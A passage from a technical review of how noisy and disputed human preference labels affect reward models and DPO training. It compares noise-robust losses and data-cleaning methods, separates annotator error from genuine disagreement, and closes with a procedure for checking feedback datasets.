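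When the two responses in a pair are similar in quality, labels with a flip rate of η contain about (1 − 2η)² as much information as clean ones. The table shows how many more labels a developer would need to make up for the loss.

| Flip rate | Equivalent share of guesses | Labels needed, compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 40% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 60% | 6.3 times |
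| 40% | 80% | 25 times |

The experiments add these flips to real datasets that already contain errors. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels would make 32% wrong rather than 40%, because some flips would correct existing errors.

Randomly flipping some training labels has little effect on how often a reward model prefers the right answer. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that flipping 30% of the labels hardly reduced accuracy on several datasets, although the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. Random flips, like random guessing, shrink the gaps between scores but don't change their order if there is enough data.

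*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested graded labels, which record how much better one answer is than another. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 84.3% with the original labels and 75.7% after half of them were replaced at random. Shifting labels along the scale did less harm, and accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%.

Wu trained two reward models on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF. For the smaller one, flipping 10% of the labels lowered test accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% flipped. The average gap between the scores of the two answers in a pair halved at a flip rate of 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Some shrinkage is expected, since under the Bradley–Terry model small gaps should halve at 25%. It would not harm a developer who only used the scores to pick the best of several answers, as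 long as the order of the scores stayed the same.

But with 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model did reverse its preference on 11% of test pairs. Accuracy on the test labels fell by only 0.9 points because the reversals largely cancelled out, with about 6% of all pairs going from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The test labels also contain errors, so the measured fall understates the true one. If a quarter of them were wrong at random, a two-point fall in true accuracy would appear as a one-point fall. The model also relied more on superficial features as noise increased. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

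Wu tested whether this affected the choice of answers by having each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 requests. The model trained on unflipped labels then scored the picks. The benefit of choosing shrank as the flip rate rose, and disappeared at 50%. Wu adds that even the worst reward models gave their picks higher scores when there were more answers to choose from. That would happen with any scores, including random ones, because the highest of 64 scores is usually above the highest of eight.

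Bad labels do more visible harm to the language models trained on them. Gao and colleagues trained a small model with DPO to summarise posts and continue conversations, then measured how often a larger reward model preferred its answers to those from before DPO. With up to 30% of labels flipped, each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, another ten points of noise could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% and did harm at 50%. The decline may be so steep at the end because going from 30% to 40% removes three quarters of the remaining information, as the table above shows.

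### Flips that follow a pattern

Random flips are the mildest kind of bad label because they favour no type of answer. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared them with flips that depended on answer length, using a language model trained on HH-RLHF. The table shows how often the model scored the preferred test answer higher than the rejected one. Dr. DPO and GAPO are variants of DPO designed to tolerate noise.

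| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, random flips | GAPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% | 62.8% | 56.6% |
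| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

For ordinary DPO, flipping 10% of the labels by length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. To see how this can happen, suppose the longer answer is better in half the pairs, and annotators who like long answers flip 20% of all the labels, always in favour of the longer one. The longer answer now wins in 70% of pairs, compared with 50% if the flips were random, so a model can predict most labels from length alone.

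Dr. DPO did better than DPO with 10% of labels flipped by length, but worse at 20% and above, where its accuracy fell below chance. It gives more influence to labels that the model already fits well, so if the model has learned a false rule about length, Dr. DPO will probably give less influence to the correct labels that contradict that rule.

The evidence conflicts on whether flips do more harm when they are concentrated among close pairs. Two of the three kinds of noise that Gao and colleagues tested fell mostly on such pairs, and they did about as much harm as random flips at the same rate. But when Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller reward model's preference changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% for random flips and 23% when the 30% with the largest gaps were reversed.

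The results may differ partly because the label errors in Gao and colleagues' work were random, so the better answer in a close pair was still more likely to win. Wu reversed every pair in the chosen group, which gives a model a consistent false pattern to learn. This difference doesn't explain why reversing the clearest pairs did so little harm. The Bradley–Terry model predicts the opposite, because a wrong label on a clear pair pulls the scores together harder than one on a close pair. Wu's finding needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to decide which labels to check.

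### Losses that correct for a known flip rate

Methods such as RGPO, from Huang and colleagues, require a record of who gave each label. Without one, a developer can still change how training uses the labels. The simplest way is label smoothing, which discourages extreme scores but doesn't undo the shrinkage that flips cause. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) found that smoothing made almost no difference. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 55.2% with ordinary DPO and 55.3% with smoothing.

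Robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan published in 2024, does undo the shrinkage on average. Let L(A) be the usual penalty for a label that prefers A, and L(B) the penalty for the opposite label. When the recorded label prefers A and the flip rate is η, robust DPO uses

((1 − η)L(A) − ηL(B)) / (1 − 2η).

If A is the true preference, the dataset records A with probability 1 − η and B with probability η. Averaging the corrected penalties over these two cases cancels L(B) and leaves L(A). But a pair with one label supplies only one of the two cases, so the correction relies on the model learning from many similar pairs. The developer also has to know η.

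*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Crowd-BT's formula with the same reliability, 1 − η, for every annotator. So a label that contradicts a very confident prediction again has almost no influence.

Overestimating the flip rate does harm when careful annotators disagree. The researchers also say that it is harmless, so a developer can simply choose a high value, but their proof assumes that every pair has one answer that all careful annotators prefer. Suppose 75% of careful annotators prefer A and no labels are flipped. The true score gap is 1.10, but training with an assumed flip rate of 20% gives a gap of 2.40. With an assumed rate of 40%, no finite gap fits, and training keeps pushing the scores apart as if everyone had preferred A.

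The next table shows how often GPT-5 preferred a model's answers after preference training to its answers before. The model is one of the two smaller language models that Wang and colleagues tested.

| Method | Conversation, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | Summaries, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Label smoothing | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 61.0% | 57.0% |
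| IPO | 85.6% | 89.3% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 80.3% | 69.3% |
| Robust DPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.5% | 77.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

The corrected losses clearly beat ordinary DPO here, but label smoothing does not. Correcting flips can't explain all of the improvement, because on summaries with no added flips, the new loss gained 14 points and IPO, which doesn't correct for flips, gained just as much. IPO trains the model toward a fixed gap between the two answers instead of always pushing them further apart, so much of the improvement may come from stopping DPO from fitting individual labels too closely.

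Correcting the loss of a separate reward model helped less consistently. The robust version averaged 75.7% over the same six conditions, and the ordinary one averaged 75.5%. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-written labels, the robust version scored nearly ten points higher for one language model and five points lower for another. Wang and colleagues' version beat the ordinary loss in both cases.

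Robust DPO also did badly in the benchmark in *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025). They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on four datasets and scored its answers with a separate reward model. Robust DPO scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF. Tuning may explain the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for every method and robust DPO depends heavily on the assumed flip rate. A developer who doesn't know the flip rate can't count on the better result.

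### Removing or reversing suspect labels

A developer can also look for wrong labels before training. Gao and colleagues removed pairs whose two answers had similar scores. This improved the trained model when most errors were in such pairs, even though the best setting discarded over half the data. It did not help when labels were flipped at random, because those errors are just as common among the remaining pairs.

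That failure applies only to filters that ignore the label. A filter that compares each label with a reward model's prediction can find randomly flipped labels. Suppose 20 labels in 100 are wrong, and the reward model is right about 80% of pairs, whether or not the label is wrong. It will disagree with 16 of the wrong labels and 16 of the correct ones. Removing all 32 leaves 68 labels, of which only four (6%) are wrong. Reversing them instead fixes 16 labels and breaks 16 others, so 20 are still wrong, because the result is the same as using the model's predictions in place of the annotators' labels.

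The results of Yeh and Li's benchmark are consistent with this calculation. The benchmark compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Five of them had two versions, one that removed suspect preferences and one that reversed them. Removing gave the higher average score in 16 of the 20 comparisons between the two versions. The table shows three of these five methods.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
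|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Most of six reward models dispute the label: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Same test: reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| One AI judge disputes the label: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Same test: reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Lowest score gaps: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Same test: reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |

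Cleaning the data often made the trained model worse. With 13 methods each tested on four datasets, it raised the average score in 22 of 52 cases. Only one method, removing labels that contradicted most of the six reward models, raised it on every dataset. Some of the other results are inflated because Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data and reported the best outcome. Most methods also have a "win-tie rate" above 50% against the model trained on uncleaned data, but ties count as successes, so a method that changed nothing would score above 50% too.

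With other training algorithms, the best method improved results in 26 of 28 combinations of algorithm and dataset. It was less reliable with four other language models, improving results in 11 of 16 cases. The committee of reward models and the reward model that scored the results may favour the same kinds of response, which would exaggerate the benefit, although Yeh and Li found that GPT-4o's judgements agreed well with human ones on a sample of 50 comparisons.

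The method may also work because it removes poor requests, whatever the quality of the annotators. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 items it had marked for removal and found many such requests, including a bare greeting and a demand for product descriptions with no information about the products. Both answers to such a request tend to be bad, so reversing the label can't help. The number of removed labels is therefore not a reliable measure of spam by annotators.

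### Weighting by the reliability of the answers

*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weights each pair based on its two answers instead of its label. The method measures how typical each answer is of what the language model would write, for example by generating several answers and counting how often similar ones appear. It then uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to sort the answers into two sets, one designed to contain a correct answer at least 50% of the time and the other at least 80%. The pair's weight depends on which sets its answers belong to.

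This beat ordinary training in all 18 combinations of language model, dataset and training method, but only by 0.3 to 1.6 points on a 100-point scale. AI systems supplied the preference labels and GPT-4o scored the results, so the experiment is weak evidence about human annotators. The statistical guarantee covers only the chance that a set contains a correct answer, not the chance that any particular answer in it is correct. The weight also doesn't depend on which answer the annotator chose, so it can't be used to identify a randomly flipped label.

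Chen and colleagues also prompted the AI judge for its confidence in each preference and used the reply as the weight. The resulting model did worse than one trained without weights.

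## Telling error from real disagreement before weighting or filtering

Most weighting methods described so far treat a label as a probable mistake if it differs from the label predicted from the others. This makes sense when each comparison has one right answer, but when annotators want different things, it reduces the weight of those who are careful and consistent but outnumbered.

### How a reliability model treats a stable minority

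Suppose ten equally careful annotators compare short answers with detailed ones. Seven prefer short answers, three prefer detailed ones, and each records their own preference 90% of the time. The two groups may disagree on every pair, or only on some because one answer is plainly wrong in the others. The table shows how often a minority annotator agrees with the majority's view, and the resulting log-odds weight. A majority annotator agrees 90% of the time and has a weight of 2.20.

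| Pairs on which the two groups disagree | Minority annotator's agreement with the majority view | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 |
| A quarter | 70% | 0.85 |
| Half | 50% | 0 |
| All | 10% | −2.20 |

If the groups disagree on half the pairs, a careful minority annotator gets the same weight as someone who answers at random. If they disagree on all of them, the minority annotator's weight is negative, and their vote for the detailed answer counts as evidence for the short one. A seven-to-three vote for the short answer then gives it odds of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one. If all ten annotators had a weight of 2.20, the odds would be 9⁴, or 6,561 to one.

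Collecting more labels doesn't help, because a model in which three people reliably report the opposite of the truth fits these labels perfectly. The labels alone can't distinguish this from the three having a different taste.

A reward model has the same problem. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to all the labels gives the short answer a 66% win rate and a score gap of 0.66. Crowd-BT fits the labels best if everyone truly prefers the short answer, so training keeps widening the gap. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same formula but gives each comparison its own reliability. It depends on most comparisons being reliable and penalises the minority that do not fit, which here would mostly be the labels from the three people who like detail.

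### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The researchers called a pair of answers "diverging" if annotators preferred different answers and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded one or more likely causes for each.

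| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One answer refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| What the AI system is able to do | 4% | 4% |
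| Errors in an AI answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The table supports this less strongly than it seems, because its categories describe the AI answers and none covers annotator carelessness. If someone guessed on a pair with one long and one short answer, the pair would probably count as a disagreement about length. How often annotators disagree doesn't settle the question either, because four annotators who share every preference but each slip 10% of the time will still fail to agree unanimously on 34% of pairs.

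The study's evidence about reward models is stronger. For one model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap between the scores of the two answers in a pair was 1.57 when annotators agreed on the better one, 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. An AI system trained with this reward model would therefore learn to favour one side of a strong disagreement almost as firmly as it favours an answer that everyone likes.

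A small score gap is not a reliable sign that a pair is contested. When Zhang and colleagues compared contested MultiPref pairs with agreed ones, a Bradley–Terry model gave the contested pair the smaller gap only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice did not help. Even a perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of zero both when every annotator is indifferent and when half strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other.

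The researchers' remedy is a reward model that predicts an average score and a variance for each answer, where a large variance means people are likely to disagree about it. The model chose the preferred answer about as accurately as the ordinary model and ranked contested pairs above agreed ones 62% of the time on MultiPref. This ranking is an improvement but is still too unreliable for deciding which pairs need special treatment.

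AI judges also tend to choose a winner even when annotators disagree. The judge Zhang and colleagues tested chose one in 74% of MultiPref pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73% of pairs where they agreed. Many of the gains reported for the weighting methods in earlier sections come from benchmarks with AI judges. If a judge favors the same responses as the majority, a method that suppresses minority preferences may score higher for that reason alone.

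In later work, Huang and colleagues assume one true preference for each pair, which they describe as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, instead try to separate the sources of disagreement: difficult items, an annotator's lasting habits, momentary mistakes, and stable differences in interpretation.

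Chew and colleagues used 500 items on which four people had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their reasons. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the labels and reasons without knowing who had written them. The researchers compared two definitions of error:

- If an error is a departure from the consensus, error rates varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale).
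- If an error is a label that its own author later rejected, error rates varied greatly between annotators (1.19) and hardly at all between items (0.05).

So the items that drew the most dissent were not the ones on which people later changed their minds, which suggests that much of the dissent came from people reading the items differently. But four people are too few to tell us much about annotators in general. Having people review their own reasons may also be a lenient test, since Wu found that people readily defend choices they never made.

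### When annotators contradict themselves

Disagreement is worth preserving only if people hold the views they record. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that they often don't. In surveys dating back to the 1960s, people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artefact comes from a faulty or misunderstood task. A genuine preference may be firm or still forming.

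Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two datasets. In PRISM, people talked to AI systems and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called the two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs, and the median PluriHarms annotator on 37%.

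Neither figure measures how often people change their minds about the same thing. The paper's main table lists 683 PRISM pairs, of which only 20% are inconsistent. The 56% figure better fits a pool of about 43,900 pairs in the appendix, of which 55% are inconsistent. PRISM participants scored several models' answers to the same opening message, so the larger pool probably consists mainly of pairs of different answers to one message, which people have good reason to score differently. Even in the main table, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers.

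The 37% comes from seven pairs of PluriHarms requests. In four of them, the researchers expected annotators to rate one request as more harmful. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One of these pairs concerned overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and its two versions had average ratings of 80 and 65, so people may have seen a real difference. Two questions about finding security flaws in an app are better evidence of instability, because 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart even though their averages were 48 and 49.

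The most direct evidence is 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator scored the same model's identical reply to an identical message at least 15 points apart. The researchers classified these by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
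| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% in the table is the share of non-attitudes among cases the researchers selected for their large differences, not among all annotators' answers. They also classified all 18 cases about greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could hold a stable preference about such content. But the same text may have appeared in a different setting. A plain greeting can look worse beside a livelier one, and whether "yes, let's change the topic" is a good reply depends on the conversation before it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce the same scores.

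Their next result concerns the effect on combined labels. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes and divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance of random selections of that person's ratings. The half of annotators with the lower ratios, whom the researchers call more consistent, rated content 13 points more harmful on average. The correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65.

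This ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Suppose one person rates five requests about weapons 90, 92, 94, 96 and 98, and another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If their ratings across all themes are equally spread out, the first will seem far more consistent, although both might give the same ratings if asked again. The second may just be better at distinguishing mild requests from severe ones. The 13-point difference therefore doesn't show that unreliable people are more permissive, and a filter based on the ratio could remove a careful minority with a higher threshold for harm.

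Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. That figure appears to be the sum of two results in the appendix, from simulations with five annotators per request. Of the 150 requests, 17 verdicts (11%) changed when all five annotators came from the more consistent half, and 11 (7%) changed when all five came from the less consistent half. The simulation also removed half the annotators, not just the worst, and 64% of the requests came from the middle of the harm scale, where small changes can reverse a verdict. A useful comparison would be how many verdicts change when a random half of the annotators is removed.

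Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a more elaborate statistical model could absorb these inconsistencies. They reply that an answer with no information needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, which is a good reason to look for the cause of an inconsistency. Their further claim that inconsistency leans towards permissiveness rests on the doubtful ratio. They also argue that systematic errors don't average out in large datasets, which is true, but they have not trained a reward model to find out how much harm these errors do.

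Ghafouri and colleagues also answer the objection that annotators were just inattentive, saying that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. The cause may not matter for weighting, since someone who scores the same greeting 10 and 100 provides little information whether they were distracted or had no opinion. They answer the objection about cost by saying that repeating a small share of items is enough to be useful. They also argue that human judgements will remain important in safety training even if AI feedback replaces many of them, and they accept that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets.

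### What the annotators are for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that how much a consistent minority's labels should count depends on the annotators' role. They may be extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may be providing evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may represent the public, with authority to decide how the system should behave. The table applies these roles to a stable seven-to-three split.

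| Role | What the split means | What to record | Should agreement affect weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Some annotators have misread what the designers want | The answer the designers would give | Yes, agreement with the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | Some annotators are wrong | The most probable answer | Yes, if errors are independent |
| Evidence about a community's views | The community is probably divided | The 70–30 split | No |
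| Authority to decide | Some annotators lost a vote | The result of a fair decision rule | No |

For the last role, Coyne treats majority rule as a reasonable starting point, but one that needs further moral argument, especially if the same group keeps losing. Coyne would let designers choose a system's tone, ask knowledgeable annotators about medication doses, consult community opinion on offensive language, and give representative annotators a say in how the system handles political controversy.

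OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT mostly fits the first role. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly by agreement with their own labels, with a soft cut-off of 75%. The same screening would defeat the purpose of a survey of public opinion. Coyne calls this kind of conflict "self-defeat" and recommends collecting separate labels for each quality, with a suitable role for each. That would cost more than asking only which answer is better overall, but an overall choice doesn't show whether an annotator objected to an answer's facts or its tone.

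Unclear instructions can also create disagreement. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have judged this by company policy, community standards or their own opinions. Two people may then disagree because they are answering different questions. Clearer instructions would help, whereas a reliability weight would only favour the more common interpretation.

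When the aim is to measure a community's views, a filter based on agreement can do more damage than the spam it removes. If 30% of careful annotators prefer detailed answers and one label in five is a random guess, the recorded share is 34%, an error of four percentage points. A filter that removes the whole minority reduces its share to zero, an error of 30 points. Random clicks aren't opinions, so the organiser still needs ways to detect them that don't depend on agreement with the majority.

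### A checking procedure for feedback datasets

The next table covers the same ten annotators and adds two kinds of spammer. It assumes that the two groups disagree on half the pairs and that slips are independent each time. The organiser shows the answers in random order at first and repeats some pairs later.

| Annotator | Agrees with majority view, all pairs | Agrees where both groups agree | Repeats own choice, same order | Repeats own choice, order swapped |
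|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority member | 90% | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Minority member | 50% | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Random guesser | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The first column doesn't separate the minority member from either spammer, but the other columns do. An organiser can collect this information in the following order.

1. **Keep annotator identities and skips.** Store a pseudonym for each annotator with every label, along with skips, ties, the display order and the time. These records make it possible to find people who guess, and groups who share a view. HelpSteer2 didn't record who gave each label, and its original release left out pairs with high disagreement, so it was poorly suited to either task. Identities won't reveal that several people share an account or that one person has many.

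2. **Repeat some items.** Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between and 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that a 5% repetition rate adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. With 20 repeats, a cut-off of 14 matching answers would miss about 6% of random guessers and wrongly flag about 5% of careful annotators like those in the table. The researchers behind *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how people want robots to behave, use repeated answers to judge annotation quality because they expect participants to disagree with one another. Repeats detect guessing and passing slips. They miss people who consistently misunderstand the task, and those who follow a fixed rule or copy from the same chatbot. Some repeated pairs should be clear ones, because even a careful person who would choose A 60% of the time will repeat their choice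 only 52% of the time.

3. **Swap the order of the answers.** Swap it on about half of the repeats, so that a habit of choosing one side can be distinguished from an unstable preference. The Bradley–Terry model can also include a term for display order, as *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting AI judges, notes. If the first of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time, this term is log 1.5, or 0.41. It should be estimated for each person where possible, since one person's habit of choosing the first answer can cancel another's habit of choosing the second. The same check is useful for AI annotators: in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), all three models tested showed some dependence on order. Swapping doesn't detect a fixed preference for long answers, or distinguish a genuine one from a lazy shortcut.

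4. **Add control questions only where a right answer exists.** One answer could contain a plain factual error, or merely repeat the user's message, as in the PRISM example that someone scored 47. Such questions detect people who don't read the answers or lack the necessary knowledge. They miss annotators who recognise the controls and guess on everything else. A control question about tone or politics measures agreement with whoever wrote the key, which is appropriate only if the annotators' job is to extend the designers' judgement.

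5. **Compare results with and without weights.** Combine the labels or train the reward model both ways, then read the pairs on which the results differ. For a filter, also remove the same number of annotators at random several times, to see how many changes come merely from having fewer people. The comparison shows whether weighting matters, but not which result is better. Testing both versions on majority labels won't answer that question, because a model that ignores the minority can do well on such a test. It is more informative to measure how well each version predicts the later choices of people who repeated their own answers reliably, including those in the minority.

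6. **Inspect who loses influence.** Start with the number of labels each person gave. Huang and colleagues found that the annotators with the lowest estimated reliability in MultiPref were mostly people who had labelled very few pairs, so their scores said little about their skill. Then check whether the people with low weights agree with one another. In the example, two minority members choose the same answer 82% of the time, while two random guessers do so 50% of the time. Chew and colleagues suggest a related test, which looks for pairs of annotators who endorse each other's labels more often than the difficulty of the items would explain.

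Comparing demographic groups is useful but may miss a minority. In PluriHarms, annotators' personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Looking for agreement among low-weight annotators can miss a view held by only one person, and it can mistake people who copied the same source for a real minority. If a group's members give the same answers when items are repeated or shown in a different order, and they pass the factual controls, disagreement alone is not a good reason to reduce their weight. On questions of taste or values, the organiser can keep their labels at full weight or use them to train a separate score.
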